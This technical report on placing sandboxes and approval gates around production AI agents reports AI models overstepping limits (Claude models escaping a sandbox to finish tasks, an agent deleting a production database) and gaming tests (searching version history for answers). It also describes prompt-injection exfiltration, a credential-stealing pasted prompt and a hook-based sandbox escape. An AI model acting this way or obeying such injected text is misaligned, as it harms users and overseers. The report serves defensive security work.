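# Where to place sandboxes and human approval gates for AI agents in production infrastructure

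## The parts of an agent deployment and what the two controls do

An AI agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) takes from the software developer Simon Willison. The model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next action until the task ends. Once a company connects an agent to its production infrastructure (the servers, databases and networks that serve its customers), the agent can restart a server or delete a table. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that level of access is now routine there.

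Companies limit this access mainly with two controls. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses code can reach. An approval gate holds an action until an authorized person allows or refuses it. Where to place them depends on the path an action takes through the deployment.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose an alert reports rising errors in the checkout service of an online shop. The harness, which is the program that runs the loop, receives the alert. It sends the model a message containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the text of the alert. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a search of the checkout logs for the last fifteen minutes. The model can only return text, so nothing has happened yet in any company system.

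The harness reads the request and routes it. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* assigns the harness the agent loop, model calls, tool-call routing, approvals and run state. Commands and file edits happen in the sandbox.

If the model asks to run code, such as a script that counts error types, the harness sends the code to the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents, treats the sandbox as another tool. The harness passes in a name and an input and gets back a string of text. If the sandbox crashes, the harness reports the crash to the model as a failed tool call, and the model can ask to retry in a new sandbox. Traffic that the script sends out of the sandbox, called egress, should pass through an egress proxy, a server that can refuse, log or alter it. The proxy usually has an allowlist of permitted destinations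 and refuses traffic to any others.

A request to a company system, such as the log search, goes instead to a tool gateway, a service that checks every tool call against rules (this agent may read logs, for example, but may not delete them). The log system also requires proof of identity, so a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox, holds the password or token and attaches it to the permitted request. In Anthropic's hosted service, a proxy handles this step. It receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credentials from a vault and makes the call, so neither the generated code nor the harness ever holds the credentials.

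The log system runs the search and returns the result to the harness, which adds it to the list of messages and calls the model again. The harness also writes each step to the session log, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* defines as an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result. Engineers can reconstruct a whole run from this log. The cycle ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit. Many deployments merge or omit some of these parts, and some run the harness itself inside the sandbox.

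### What a sandbox does and what a gate does

A sandbox limits what code can reach. If it has no route to the production database, no script inside it can connect, whether the script is helpful, mistaken or malicious, and the limit works without anyone having to understand the script. The limit also applies to any process the script starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, notes that package managers and test runners inherit the boundaries of the command that launched them.

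A gate checks whether a particular action, with its specific arguments, is authorised at that moment. The answer can depend on the action's purpose and circumstances. Restarting a server may be right during an outage, but the same command may be wrong an hour later. A person can weigh purpose and circumstances, but this takes time and attention. Some products use a second model instead of a person, which is called a classifier gate.

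Coding agents expose the two controls as separate settings. A Codex user chooses a sandbox mode (read-only, writing within the working folder, or no restrictions) and, independently, an approval policy (ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when a task needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask). Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, separates permission modes, which determine whether a tool call runs, from the sandbox, which restricts what a command can access once it runs. A user can turn the prompts for sandboxed commands on or off without changing the file and network limits. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* distinguish between what the agent can touch and when it must ask. In both products, however, an approval can let a command run outside the sandbox, so a careless approval can also remove the sandbox's restrictions.

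Anthropic's containment report describes an attack that a sandbox did not stop. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The allowlist for outgoing traffic included the address of Anthropic's own programming interface (API), which the product needs to work. In the attack, which an outside party disclosed, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's address was on the list. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. It now regards each entry on an allowlist as a grant of every function available at that address. The same problem is plainer with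 an agent that may write to a database, since a sandbox that permits the connection will also permit a destructive query.

The limits of a gate are clear from an incident at PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses and lost its production database in April 2026. According to the founder's account, reported by Tom's Hardware, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database in nine seconds, and the hosting company's systems then wiped the backups. Abdelwahab gives the side of the host, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In that account, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent a single deletion request to Railway's API.

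Railway already had safeguards against this. A person who deletes a storage volume in its dashboard has to confirm the deletion and can undo it for 48 hours, and Railway's own operations agent stages destructive operations for the user to review. The API had no such step, so it checked the token, which was valid, and deleted the volume at once. Railway says it has recovered the data and the backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard. Railway's release note of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API.

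Railway's safeguards lacked complete mediation, the property that every route to an effect passes through the check. Pirch and colleagues warn that a sandbox, too, protects completely only if it mediates all relevant effects, and that one helper tool outside it or one unfiltered channel is enough to undo the protection. Claude Code's sandboxing is easy to misjudge because the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file tools and connectors to other services run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules.

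Each control can sometimes make up for a gap in the other. A sandbox that kept the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the API allowed. A gate might not have prevented the Cowork upload. The approver would have seen a request to Anthropic's own address, which the product contacts all the time, and would have had to notice that the key in it wasn't the user's.

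### Causes of harm and blast radius

Anthropic's report sorts the risks by where the harmful action originates:

- **User misuse.** A user directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The report's examples run from asking the agent to bypass an annoying check, through destructive commands that the user does not understand, to deliberate harm.
- **Model misbehaviour.** The agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox in order to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. It expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors and to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.
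- **Outside attack.** Someone reaches the agent through its tools, files or network access. This includes conventional attacks on the software around the model. It also includes prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads, or slipped into what a user pastes, turn the agent to someone else's purpose.

Railway attributes the PocketOS deletion to model misbehaviour, while the Cowork upload was an outside attack. Other incidents are harder to classify. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. The attacker's instruction came through a legitimate user, and Anthropic says its model-level defences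 had nothing anomalous to detect.

How well an approval gate works depends largely on the cause of the harmful action. It works reasonably well against model misbehaviour, because the approver knows the task and can see that the proposed action isn't part of it. It does little against misuse when the person who gave the instruction also approves the result. The same is true when that person is an employee who pasted in an attacker's prompt, believing it was harmless. A sandbox works the same way in all these cases, because credentials kept out of it can't leak from it.

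This is why Anthropic separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. The second quantity is the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with everything it can reach, regardless of its assigned task. The PocketOS agent had a small task, but the token it found covered everything in the customer's Railway account, across every workspace. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, or to one environment within a single project, such as the staging copy where developers test changes. With a token for staging alone, the same request could not have touched the production volume.

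An incident at Amazon shows why limiting an agent's access is useful even when the cause of a failure is disputed. In December 2025 a disruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Decoder covered a Financial Times report that blamed an AI coding tool, as well as Amazon's reply that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. If Amazon is right, the access was too broad, and even if the newspaper is right, the tool needed that access to do the damage.

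A company can shrink the blast radius by removing access, for example by giving an agent a read-only database account. It can also make effects reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay. The agent can still reach the same systems, but its worst request can permanently destroy less. An approval gate mostly reduces the likelihood of a destructive action. The worst case still includes any destructive action an approver might allow, and approvers often say yes. Claude Code users, for example, accepted about 93% of prompts.

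### The running example

This report uses one deployment throughout to make placements easier to compare. The company is imaginary, and all its numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

An online shop uses an operations agent to investigate alerts during an eight-hour working day. The agent handles 200 alerts a day and makes about 60 tool calls for each, or 12,000 calls in all. It reads logs, runs diagnostic scripts, and proposes 40 code changes and 4 database changes a day. Under the default settings of its harness, 30% of the calls, or 3,600, would prompt a person for approval. Claude Code launched with similar defaults, which let it read freely but required approval for writing files, running shell commands and using the network.

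The agent touches seven systems. The last column assumes that nothing restricts its access to them.

| System | What the agent does there | Worst result with unrestricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring service | Receives alerts, reads measurements | Silences alerts during a real outage |
| Log store | Searches recent entries | Leaks customer data from the logs, deletes evidence |
| Production servers | Runs diagnostic scripts against them | Stops the shop, installs hostile code |
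| Code repository | Reads code, proposes 40 changes a day | Inserts a hidden flaw into the main version |
| Deployment pipeline | Reads the status of recent releases | Releases untested code to all customers |
| Production database | Reads table structures, proposes 4 changes a day | Deletes or copies out all customer records |
| Ticket system | Writes up its findings | Misleads staff, publishes secrets |

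All three causes of harm can arise here. An engineer under pressure may tell the agent to skip a check. The agent may settle on a destructive fix, as the one at PocketOS did. Web services commonly log parts of the requests they receive, so an outsider who can send the shop a request may be able to place text in the logs without breaking in, and the agent will read it there.

The assumed volumes constrain the design. Spread evenly over an eight-hour day, 3,600 prompts come to one every eight seconds, with 18 for each alert. The 44 proposed changes come to one about every eleven minutes. The agent is supposed to alter the shop's code or data only through these proposed changes, but a diagnostic script with too much access could alter either without a proposal.

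## Which parts of the agent belong inside the sandbox

How much damage a diagnostic script can do depends partly on what shares the sandbox with it. Companies draw the boundary in one of three places:

- A command sandbox surrounds a single command and any processes that the command starts. The harness runs outside it, on the same machine.
- A whole-agent sandbox surrounds the harness too. It also takes in the harness's file tools, its hooks (commands that it runs automatically at set moments, such as start-up) and its local tool servers (programs on the same machine that offer the agent extra tools).
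- A remote sandbox is a separate environment that stores the working files and runs the commands. The harness runs somewhere else and calls the sandbox over the network as a tool.

The model usually runs on its provider's servers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for Claude Code users, prompts and any files the agent reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox.

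### The same script in each sandbox

Suppose the shop's agent has fetched fifteen minutes of checkout logs and needs to count the errors by type. The model sends the harness a short script to save and run. But text that an attacker planted in the logs has led the model to add code that searches the surrounding files and settings for passwords and keys, then tries to send them to the attacker's server.

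Claude Code's built-in sandbox is a command sandbox. The harness's file tool saves the script to the working folder, subject to permission rules but not to the sandbox. The harness then runs the script under restrictions that the operating system enforces. By default, the script can read files elsewhere on the machine, can write only to the working folder and a temporary one, and has no network access. It counts the errors and may well find a key, but the upload fails.

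The harness then reports the blocked address to the model, which can retry the command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person has to approve this retry. But if the user has already set a rule that allows such commands, the rule also covers the retry, so the script runs unsandboxed without a prompt and the upload succeeds. Anthropic provides a strict mode that turns these retries off. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without one by default, but a separate setting makes it exit instead.

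In a whole-agent sandbox, such as a container (a packaged environment with its own files and processes), the same limits apply to the file tool and the script. The script can't search the rest of the machine, but it can search the container the harness runs in. The harness has to call the model, so in the simplest setup the container holds the access key for those calls, and the script can find it. The upload fails if the network rules block unknown addresses. If the script uses up the container's memory, the harness may crash too.

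With a remote sandbox, the harness runs on one of the shop's own servers. It sends the script to the sandbox in one call and the command to run it in another. The script can read the log excerpt and anything else the shop has copied into the sandbox. The sandbox contains no key for the model and no password for the log store, because the earlier log search went from the harness through the tool gateway. The egress proxy blocks the upload. The harness receives the error counts as text, and it keeps running if the script crashes the sandbox.

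| | Command sandbox | Whole-agent sandbox | Remote sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Same machine, outside the limits | Inside, beside the script | Separate machine |
| File tools | Often outside the limits | Inside | Act on files in the sandbox through remote calls |
| Hooks and local tool servers | Often outside the limits | Inside | Depends on the product |
| If the script breaks its environment | Harness may survive, but shares the machine | Harness can fail too | Harness continues |
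| Delay for each command | No network trip | No network trip | One network round trip |

Vendors divide the work of a remote sandbox in different ways. With OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the customer's application runs the harness. OpenAI also sells a service in which it runs the harness and can supply the sandbox. It added the SDK's harness and sandbox features in April 2026 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution*, 2026).

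Customers of that service can keep the sandbox on their own machines by installing a small program there. According to OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the program runs shell commands, reads and writes files and uses local tool servers at the harness's request. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes an equivalent in which a process on the customer's infrastructure picks up work from a queue while Anthropic keeps running the agent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* advertises that sensitive files and services stay within the customer's perimeter. But command output still has to go back to the harness, so a script that prints a customer record sends that record out of the perimeter.

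### Why many teams keep the harness outside

Rivet, which sells software for hosting agent harnesses, says the industry is moving towards running the harness outside the sandbox for mature projects. Its *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* says OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp have recently released platforms that work this way. A company can sometimes get the benefit of this arrangement without moving the harness.

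One argument for keeping the harness and session log outside the sandbox is that a run can then survive a crash. Anthropic's Managed Agents service originally kept the harness, the session log and the generated code in one container, so when a container failed, the session was lost. When a container stopped responding, engineers couldn't tell whether the harness had a bug, the event stream had dropped data or the container had gone offline, because all three looked the same from outside. To find out, they had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held user data, so Anthropic says it essentially could not debug these failures.

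Rivet lists ordinary causes of a broken sandbox, including a build that runs out of memory, a runaway script and a botched installation. If the retry logic runs in the same sandbox, it fails along with the work it was supposed to recover. Many sandboxes also sleep when idle, and a sleeping sandbox can't wake itself to start a scheduled task.

Crash recovery depends more on where the log is than on where the harness is. In the redesigned Managed Agents, the session log is outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one loads the log and continues from the last event. A harness inside a sandbox could recover in the same way if it wrote to a log outside the sandbox and something outside detected the crash and started a replacement.

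The log doesn't restore the working files, either. If the sandbox holding the shop's script fails, the log shows that the agent wrote a script, but the file may be lost. OpenAI therefore treats the harness's state and the workspace's contents as separate things to save.

A harness outside the sandbox is also one more service to keep running. Rivet says that on ordinary web servers that keep no state between requests, two servers may run the same agent at once and both write to its history, and a cancel request may not reach the server doing the work. If a server dies, the run is lost. Rivet's solution is its own product, which gives each agent a small, long-lived process and a database.

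Keeping secrets away from generated code is a stronger reason to separate the two. In Anthropic's original container, an attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens stored there to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' rights, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them, so it put the tokens out of the sandbox's reach instead.

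Chase, of the agent software company LangChain, adds in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (2026) that a harness inside the sandbox exposes its code and prompts, which some companies want to protect. Rivet extends the argument to approvals and audit logs. Generated code may be able to bypass an approval gate if the code that enforces the gate runs beside it, and the agent can alter any audit log it can write to. For production systems, protecting the gate and the log may matter more than protecting the model key, because the company relies on them when something else has failed.

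A company can keep some secrets out of the sandbox even when the whole agent runs inside it. When Chase wrote in February 2026, the sandbox providers E2B and Runloop were working on vaults for this purpose. A proxy outside the sandbox can also attach the model key to each request, so the harness never holds it.

Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, objects that with a harness inside the sandbox "no part of your agent can have more privileges than the bash tool does". His example is an agent with a bash tool, which runs shell commands, and a tool that fetches web pages. If both tools run inside the same sandbox, the sandbox needs web access, and any code the model generates gets that access too.

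The shop has the same problem with its logs. Its agent is allowed to search all the checkout logs, but the script needs only fifteen minutes of them. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the search tool can have broad read access and the script none. If the harness runs inside, the container needs a route to the log store, which a script can also use. A tool gateway on that route offers limited protection, because a script that can copy the harness's session token can send requests that look the same as the harness's. Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other API client.

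This benefit is the hardest of the three to get by other means, but it only protects against code that bypasses the model. Text planted in the logs can still cause the model to request a search for customer addresses, and the harness will pass that request on as usual. A tool with more rights than the shell should therefore perform only one narrow task.

All three premises assume that the harness sends its commands somewhere else to run. Tuist's *Where an agent's tools should run* describes agents built into web applications, where tool calls run in the same process that serves customers. A model-written script then competes for memory and processor time with customers' requests. Tuist's toolkit, Condukt, now routes six basic operations (reading, writing, editing, running a command and two kinds of search) through one interface, so developers can change where both commands and file operations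 run without rewriting the agent. These operations still run on the host machine unless a developer chooses otherwise.

### What a harness inside the sandbox offers

The main advantage of running the whole agent inside the sandbox is simplicity. Chase notes that developers can run the same command in the sandbox as in their own terminal, so production behaves much like the environment where they tested the agent. This suits an agent that depends on particular libraries or on a complicated environment that it changes as it works. However, developers must rebuild and redeploy the container image each time they change the agent. OpenAI calls the arrangement convenient for prototypes, but warns that it puts orchestration and model-directed work within the same boundary.

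In Anthropic's original container, file edits were also direct calls to the operating system, and engineers had no interfaces between services to design. Another reason Anthropic gives for starting there is that an agent with several remote environments has to decide where to send each piece of work. That is harder than working in one shell, and earlier models couldn't do it.

Running the harness inside the sandbox also avoids a network round trip for every command. Chase considers this delay the main disadvantage of remote sandboxes, especially for agents that run many small commands. Rivet calls it negligible, estimating about 10 milliseconds per tool call within one data centre, but it reports no measurements and has a product to sell.

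The running example suggests that the delay rarely determines which parts of the agent belong inside the sandbox. If all 60 calls for an alert went to a remote sandbox, a delay of 10 milliseconds per call would add 0.6 seconds. A delay of 200 milliseconds, the top of Rivet's range for an ordinary request from a browser to an API, would add 12 seconds. The shop would hardly notice either figure in an investigation that lasts several minutes. The delay might matter more for an agent that makes thousands of small file edits in one task, although the agent could combine many of them into one script.

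A more serious argument for putting the harness inside the sandbox is that a harness outside it may have the power to make exceptions to its restrictions. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the command sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, so an injected prompt or a careless approval can remove them. Cowork's original design ran the agent loop inside a virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to let it out.

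The weakness here is the authority to grant exceptions, which a harness outside the sandbox doesn't need. A harness that can only send commands to a remote sandbox can't run them unprotected, and Claude Code's strict mode also removes the option to retry a command outside its command sandbox. The objection is still a reason to check for any setting, flag or approval that lets the harness run model-directed work on its own machine. Engineers should remove it where a person's mistake would do too much harm.

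### Two redesigns at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic described moving the Managed Agents harness out of its container, partly because some customers wanted Claude to work on resources in their private cloud networks. The old harness was built on the assumption that everything it needed was in the container with it, so those customers had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

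Anthropic found that the redesign also shortened the time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first piece of its response. The median fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile (the wait that the slowest 5% of sessions exceed) fell by more than 90%.

The gain comes from reordering the steps. In the old design, the harness couldn't call the model until a container was ready. Every session first had to copy the code repository, start the process and fetch pending events, even if it never ran any code. In the new design, the harness reads the events from the session log and calls the model immediately. It creates a container only when the model asks for something that needs one.

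Anthropic doesn't explain why the slowest sessions gained most, but it's probably because preparing the container took up a larger share of their wait. To use invented durations, if a typical session spent 6 seconds preparing its container and 4 seconds waiting for the model, skipping the preparation would cut the wait from 10 seconds to 4, or by 60%. If a large repository made preparation take 46 seconds, the same change would cut the wait from 50 seconds to 4, or by 92%.

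Anthropic published only the percentages, without waiting times in seconds, the number of sessions or a description of the tasks, so another company can't use them to predict its own gain. The percentages are also a poor measure of how long a whole task takes, because a session that runs code still waits for its container, but later in the task. The shop's agent usually begins with a log search, so it could start work at once and wait for a sandbox only when it wrote its first script.

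Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine to make the product more reliable. When the loop ran inside the virtual machine, the whole product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. The loop now runs on the user's computer, while code execution remains in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, file and web tools also keep working, while shell commands report that the workspace is unavailable.

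Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses generated code can reach. That is fair for generated code, but the agent's other actions lost a layer of protection. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* lists file reads and writes, web fetches and local tool servers among the things that now run directly on the device. The application's permission checks limit these actions, so a flaw in those checks can expose files that the virtual machine would have protected.

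Anthropic moved the local tool servers out of the virtual machine in a separate step. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some could not work there at all because they needed to interact with a database or another process on the user's computer. Outside the virtual machine, the servers run like any other program a user installs and can do the same harm. Administrators decide which ones to allow and can disable them all with a device-management setting.

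By October 2026 Anthropic had changed Cowork's default back to a whole-agent sandbox. New sessions run in the cloud, with the agent loop and generated code together in one temporary sandbox. This design keeps several of the benefits usually cited for running the harness outside the sandbox. Sessions and files save to the user's account, so they can outlast the sandbox. Tokens for connected services stay outside, and Anthropic's servers make the calls to those services. The only tokens inside the sandbox are for the current session and expire within hours. The sandbox's traffic passes through a proxy that it can't reconfigure.

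The two products suggest that the loop's location matters less once the saved state, long-lived credentials and network controls are all outside the sandbox. But Campos's objection still applies. A script that shares a sandbox with the loop may be able to use the loop's session tokens, which would give it the loop's rights until the tokens expire. A company that chooses this design should give those tokens only the rights it would be willing to give generated code.

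### Parts that end up outside by accident

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team warned in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that many products sandbox only the agent's shell commands. Hooks, local tool servers, scripts bundled with an agent's add-on skills, and file tools often run outside the sandbox.

Configuration files turn this gap into an escape route. The attack takes two sessions:

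1. Hidden instructions lead the agent to add a hook to a configuration file in its working folder. The sandbox allows this, because the agent is supposed to write files there.
2. The next time someone starts the agent, the harness reads the file and runs the hook outside the sandbox, with that person's full access.

If the file is part of a shared code repository, the hook can reach everyone who copies the repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of related flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer reviewing a proposed change copied a repository whose settings file contained an attacker's hook. Claude Code read the settings at start-up and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before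 reading or running anything from the project's configuration.

The shop is exposed to this attack because its agent proposes 40 code changes a day and engineers open them for review. A hook hidden in one of those changes could run on a reviewer's computer, which the agent can't access. NVIDIA recommends blocking every change an agent makes to its configuration files, wherever they are, and giving users no way to approve an exception. A person who wants to change one of these files has to edit it directly.

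Claude Code's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules that are separate from the sandbox settings. A sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in reading tool, and the sandbox's list of permitted network addresses doesn't limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages. An administrator who blocks a password file in the sandbox settings therefore has to block it again in the permission rules.

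GitHub's firewall for its Copilot coding agent has similar gaps. It covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover processes started during setup, before the agent begins work, or tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

Claude Code deliberately allows gaps in its sandbox by letting users list commands to run outside it, for tools that don't work inside. Anthropic warns about listing commands that act on a file in the working folder, such as one that starts the programs described in that file. The agent can write the description, then use the command to start those programs with the user's full access.

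A whole-agent sandbox closes most of these gaps during a session, because everything the harness starts runs within the same limits. Anthropic recommends one for unattended work and says the command sandbox alone isn't enough. It also publishes a tool, still a research preview, that puts the whole Claude Code process under the same kind of operating-system restrictions as the command sandbox.

The two-session attack can still work if the agent writes to a folder that someone later opens outside the sandbox. Anthropic's tool blocks writes to several dangerous files in the project's main folder. On Linux, however, it lists the blocked files only at launch, so it doesn't cover anything the session creates later, such as a newly copied repository. Anthropic therefore advises users to review those files after an unattended run. Remote sandboxes need a similar precaution, since a harness outside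 the sandbox that loads hooks from the sandbox's workspace would run the agent's code on its own server.

### Agents that may not need a sandbox

Octopus Deploy, which makes software for releasing applications, thinks a sandbox is the wrong idea for many production agents. It distinguishes local agents, which developers set up on their own computers with broad access, from shared agents, which a company builds for one task and runs as a service. It agrees that local agents benefit from a sandbox.

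Octopus Deploy considers a shared agent different because the model can act only through its tools, most of which are thin layers over existing web services that return data, send a message or start a workflow. Companies already know how to secure web services with logins, permissions, rate limits, firewalls and memory limits. Octopus Deploy argues that talk of sandboxes distracts from this work by implying that agents need a special layer of security. It makes an exception for generated scripts, which can do almost anything.

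This is partly a dispute about words, and Octopus Deploy concedes that you could call the usual collection of service controls a sandbox. The practical claim is still worth testing, because a company that accepts it will build less.

*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a later report from NVIDIA's red team, supports part of the claim. Over six months the team assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants, and found that the most common failure was missing access control. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so any colleague could use those credentials. Sandboxing the generated code would not have fixed this. The remedy is ordinary service security, which means restricting who can use the agent and limiting its rights to those of the person asking.

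The same report also shows how easily a company can misjudge a tool as narrow. A tool described as one that "saves a document" may let an agent run code even if the agent has no shell. The agent can write to a shell start-up file or a hook configuration file, and another process will later run the contents. If the tool passes file names to a command line without checking them, an attacker can also put a command in the name.

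Octopus Deploy's argument therefore holds for an agent if each tool performs a fixed operation and accepts no code or commands, no other program runs what the agent writes or loads it as configuration, and the services behind the tools check the caller's rights themselves. OpenAI gives compatible advice when it tells developers to skip the sandbox if a task needs only a short response and no lasting workspace. Even an agent that meets all these conditions can make a harmful call that its permissions allow, so it may still need an approval gate.

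The shop's agent meets the conditions when it reads measurements, searches logs, checks the status of releases and writes tickets. It fails them when it runs diagnostic scripts or proposes its 40 daily code changes. The code changes are easier to overlook. Many companies build and test a proposed change automatically before anyone reviews it, so agent-written code runs on the build machines without a person's approval. Those machines need a sandbox as much as the diagnostic scripts do. If the shop limited the agent to the first four tasks, it could do without a sandbox and put the effort into permissions.

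## How strong the isolation should be and what it costs to run

The shop's diagnostic scripts and build jobs do need a sandbox, and sandboxes vary widely in strength. A sandbox's strength depends largely on which kernel its code uses and what else runs on that kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the machine's memory, files and network. Programs use these by sending the kernel requests known as system calls. Code that exploits a flaw in a kernel can take over whatever that kernel controls.

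### Five levels of isolation

The lightest level is the operating-system process sandbox. The code runs as an ordinary process on the machine's own kernel, which blocks its access to certain files and network connections. Claude Code's command sandbox works this way. A kernel flaw or a careless setting can expose the whole machine. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that letting sandboxed code reach the control socket of Docker, a common program for running containers, effectively gives that code full access to the host.

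Process sandboxes start quickly because there is little to set up. *Sandlock* (2026), a research system, has a design goal of starting in under 10 milliseconds. The paper argues that a container can be more machinery than a 50-millisecond Python command warrants.

The next level is the container, whose system calls also go to the host's kernel. Every container on the machine shares that kernel, so *Tracekit Box* (2026) counts a kernel bug in one container as a bug in all of them.

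gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), a part called the Sentry intercepts most system calls and handles them itself, while a second part, the Gofer, deals with files. Each container gets its own pair. An attacker has to break the Sentry first and then attack the host's kernel through the limited set of calls the Sentry can make. The separation isn't total, because sandboxes started from the same image may share cached files on the host, and timing differences in that cache can leak information between them.

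gVisor's costs are modest for most agents. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40% more overhead when reading files in sequence. A model response in the same deployment took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Compatibility can take more work, since gVisor has to reproduce Linux's behaviour closely enough for every program the agent runs. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for training agents. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, describe more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with plain containers, along with targeted fixes for real workloads.

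A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and only a few simulated devices. Code that breaks this kernel controls only that virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker is the best-known program for running microVMs. *AI agent sandboxing in 2026* (manveerc) repeats its headline figures of about 125 milliseconds to start and about 5 MB of extra memory.

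Sandboxes on a hosted service may take longer to start. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives a start time of about 150 milliseconds for E2B, a provider that uses Firecracker. Rivet's *Benchmarks* put E2B's median at 440 milliseconds in March 2026, with the slowest 1% of starts taking more than 3,150 milliseconds. Rivet, which sells a competing product, measured the full time from the request to the first running code.

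A full virtual machine simulates a more complete computer than a microVM does and can run almost any operating system. It separates code from the host's kernel in much the same way, but its extra simulated devices give an attacker more to probe. Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine on users' desktops. The shop would have little reason to use one on its servers unless a script needed a different operating system.

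The table adds two sources on hosting and start-up. Edera's *Kata vs Firecracker vs gVisor*, a vendor's comparison, notes that gVisor works on servers that can't run virtual machines. *micro containers* is one developer's informal test of a 3 MB program under several systems, and its figures are useful only as orders of magnitude.

| Level | Kernel the code talks to | What a flaw in that kernel exposes | Start-up | Added memory | Hosting |
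|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | The whole machine | Under 10 ms (Sandlock's goal) | Very little | Most machines, after some setup |
| Container | The host's | The machine and all its containers | About 20 ms (informal test), seconds in a busy cluster | Little | Any Linux server |
| gVisor | Its own, running as a program | One container, unless the attacker finds a second flaw | Similar to a container | Small and mostly fixed, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide* | Any Linux server |
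| MicroVM | Its own | One virtual machine, unless the attacker finds a second flaw | 125 to 440 ms | About 5 MB, plus the guest system | A physical server, or a cloud server that allows virtual machines inside it |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | The same as a microVM | About 500 ms (informal test) or more | A whole operating system | The same as a microVM, or a desktop computer |

Compatibility can depend as much on the product as on the isolation level. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 capability tests on five sandboxes for coding agents. Docker Sandboxes and the paper's own system passed 19, and the other three passed 12.

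### Choosing a level

Anthropic gives one reason not to spend the whole security budget on kernel isolation. It reports that gVisor and the virtual machines in its products have been dependable, but that the egress proxy it built itself failed in the Cowork upload described earlier. However, those products already had strong isolation, so their record isn't evidence that plain containers would have been enough.

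Amazon chose plain containers for Sandman, a service that supplies sandboxes for training AI models. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sandman* that generated code runs with administrator rights in containers that share a kernel with other workloads. They don't claim that this protects against a malicious workload on the same kernel. Stronger isolation was hard to adopt because microVMs need special servers and gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outgoing traffic. A company that moves to stronger isolation should therefore check that its network rules still work.

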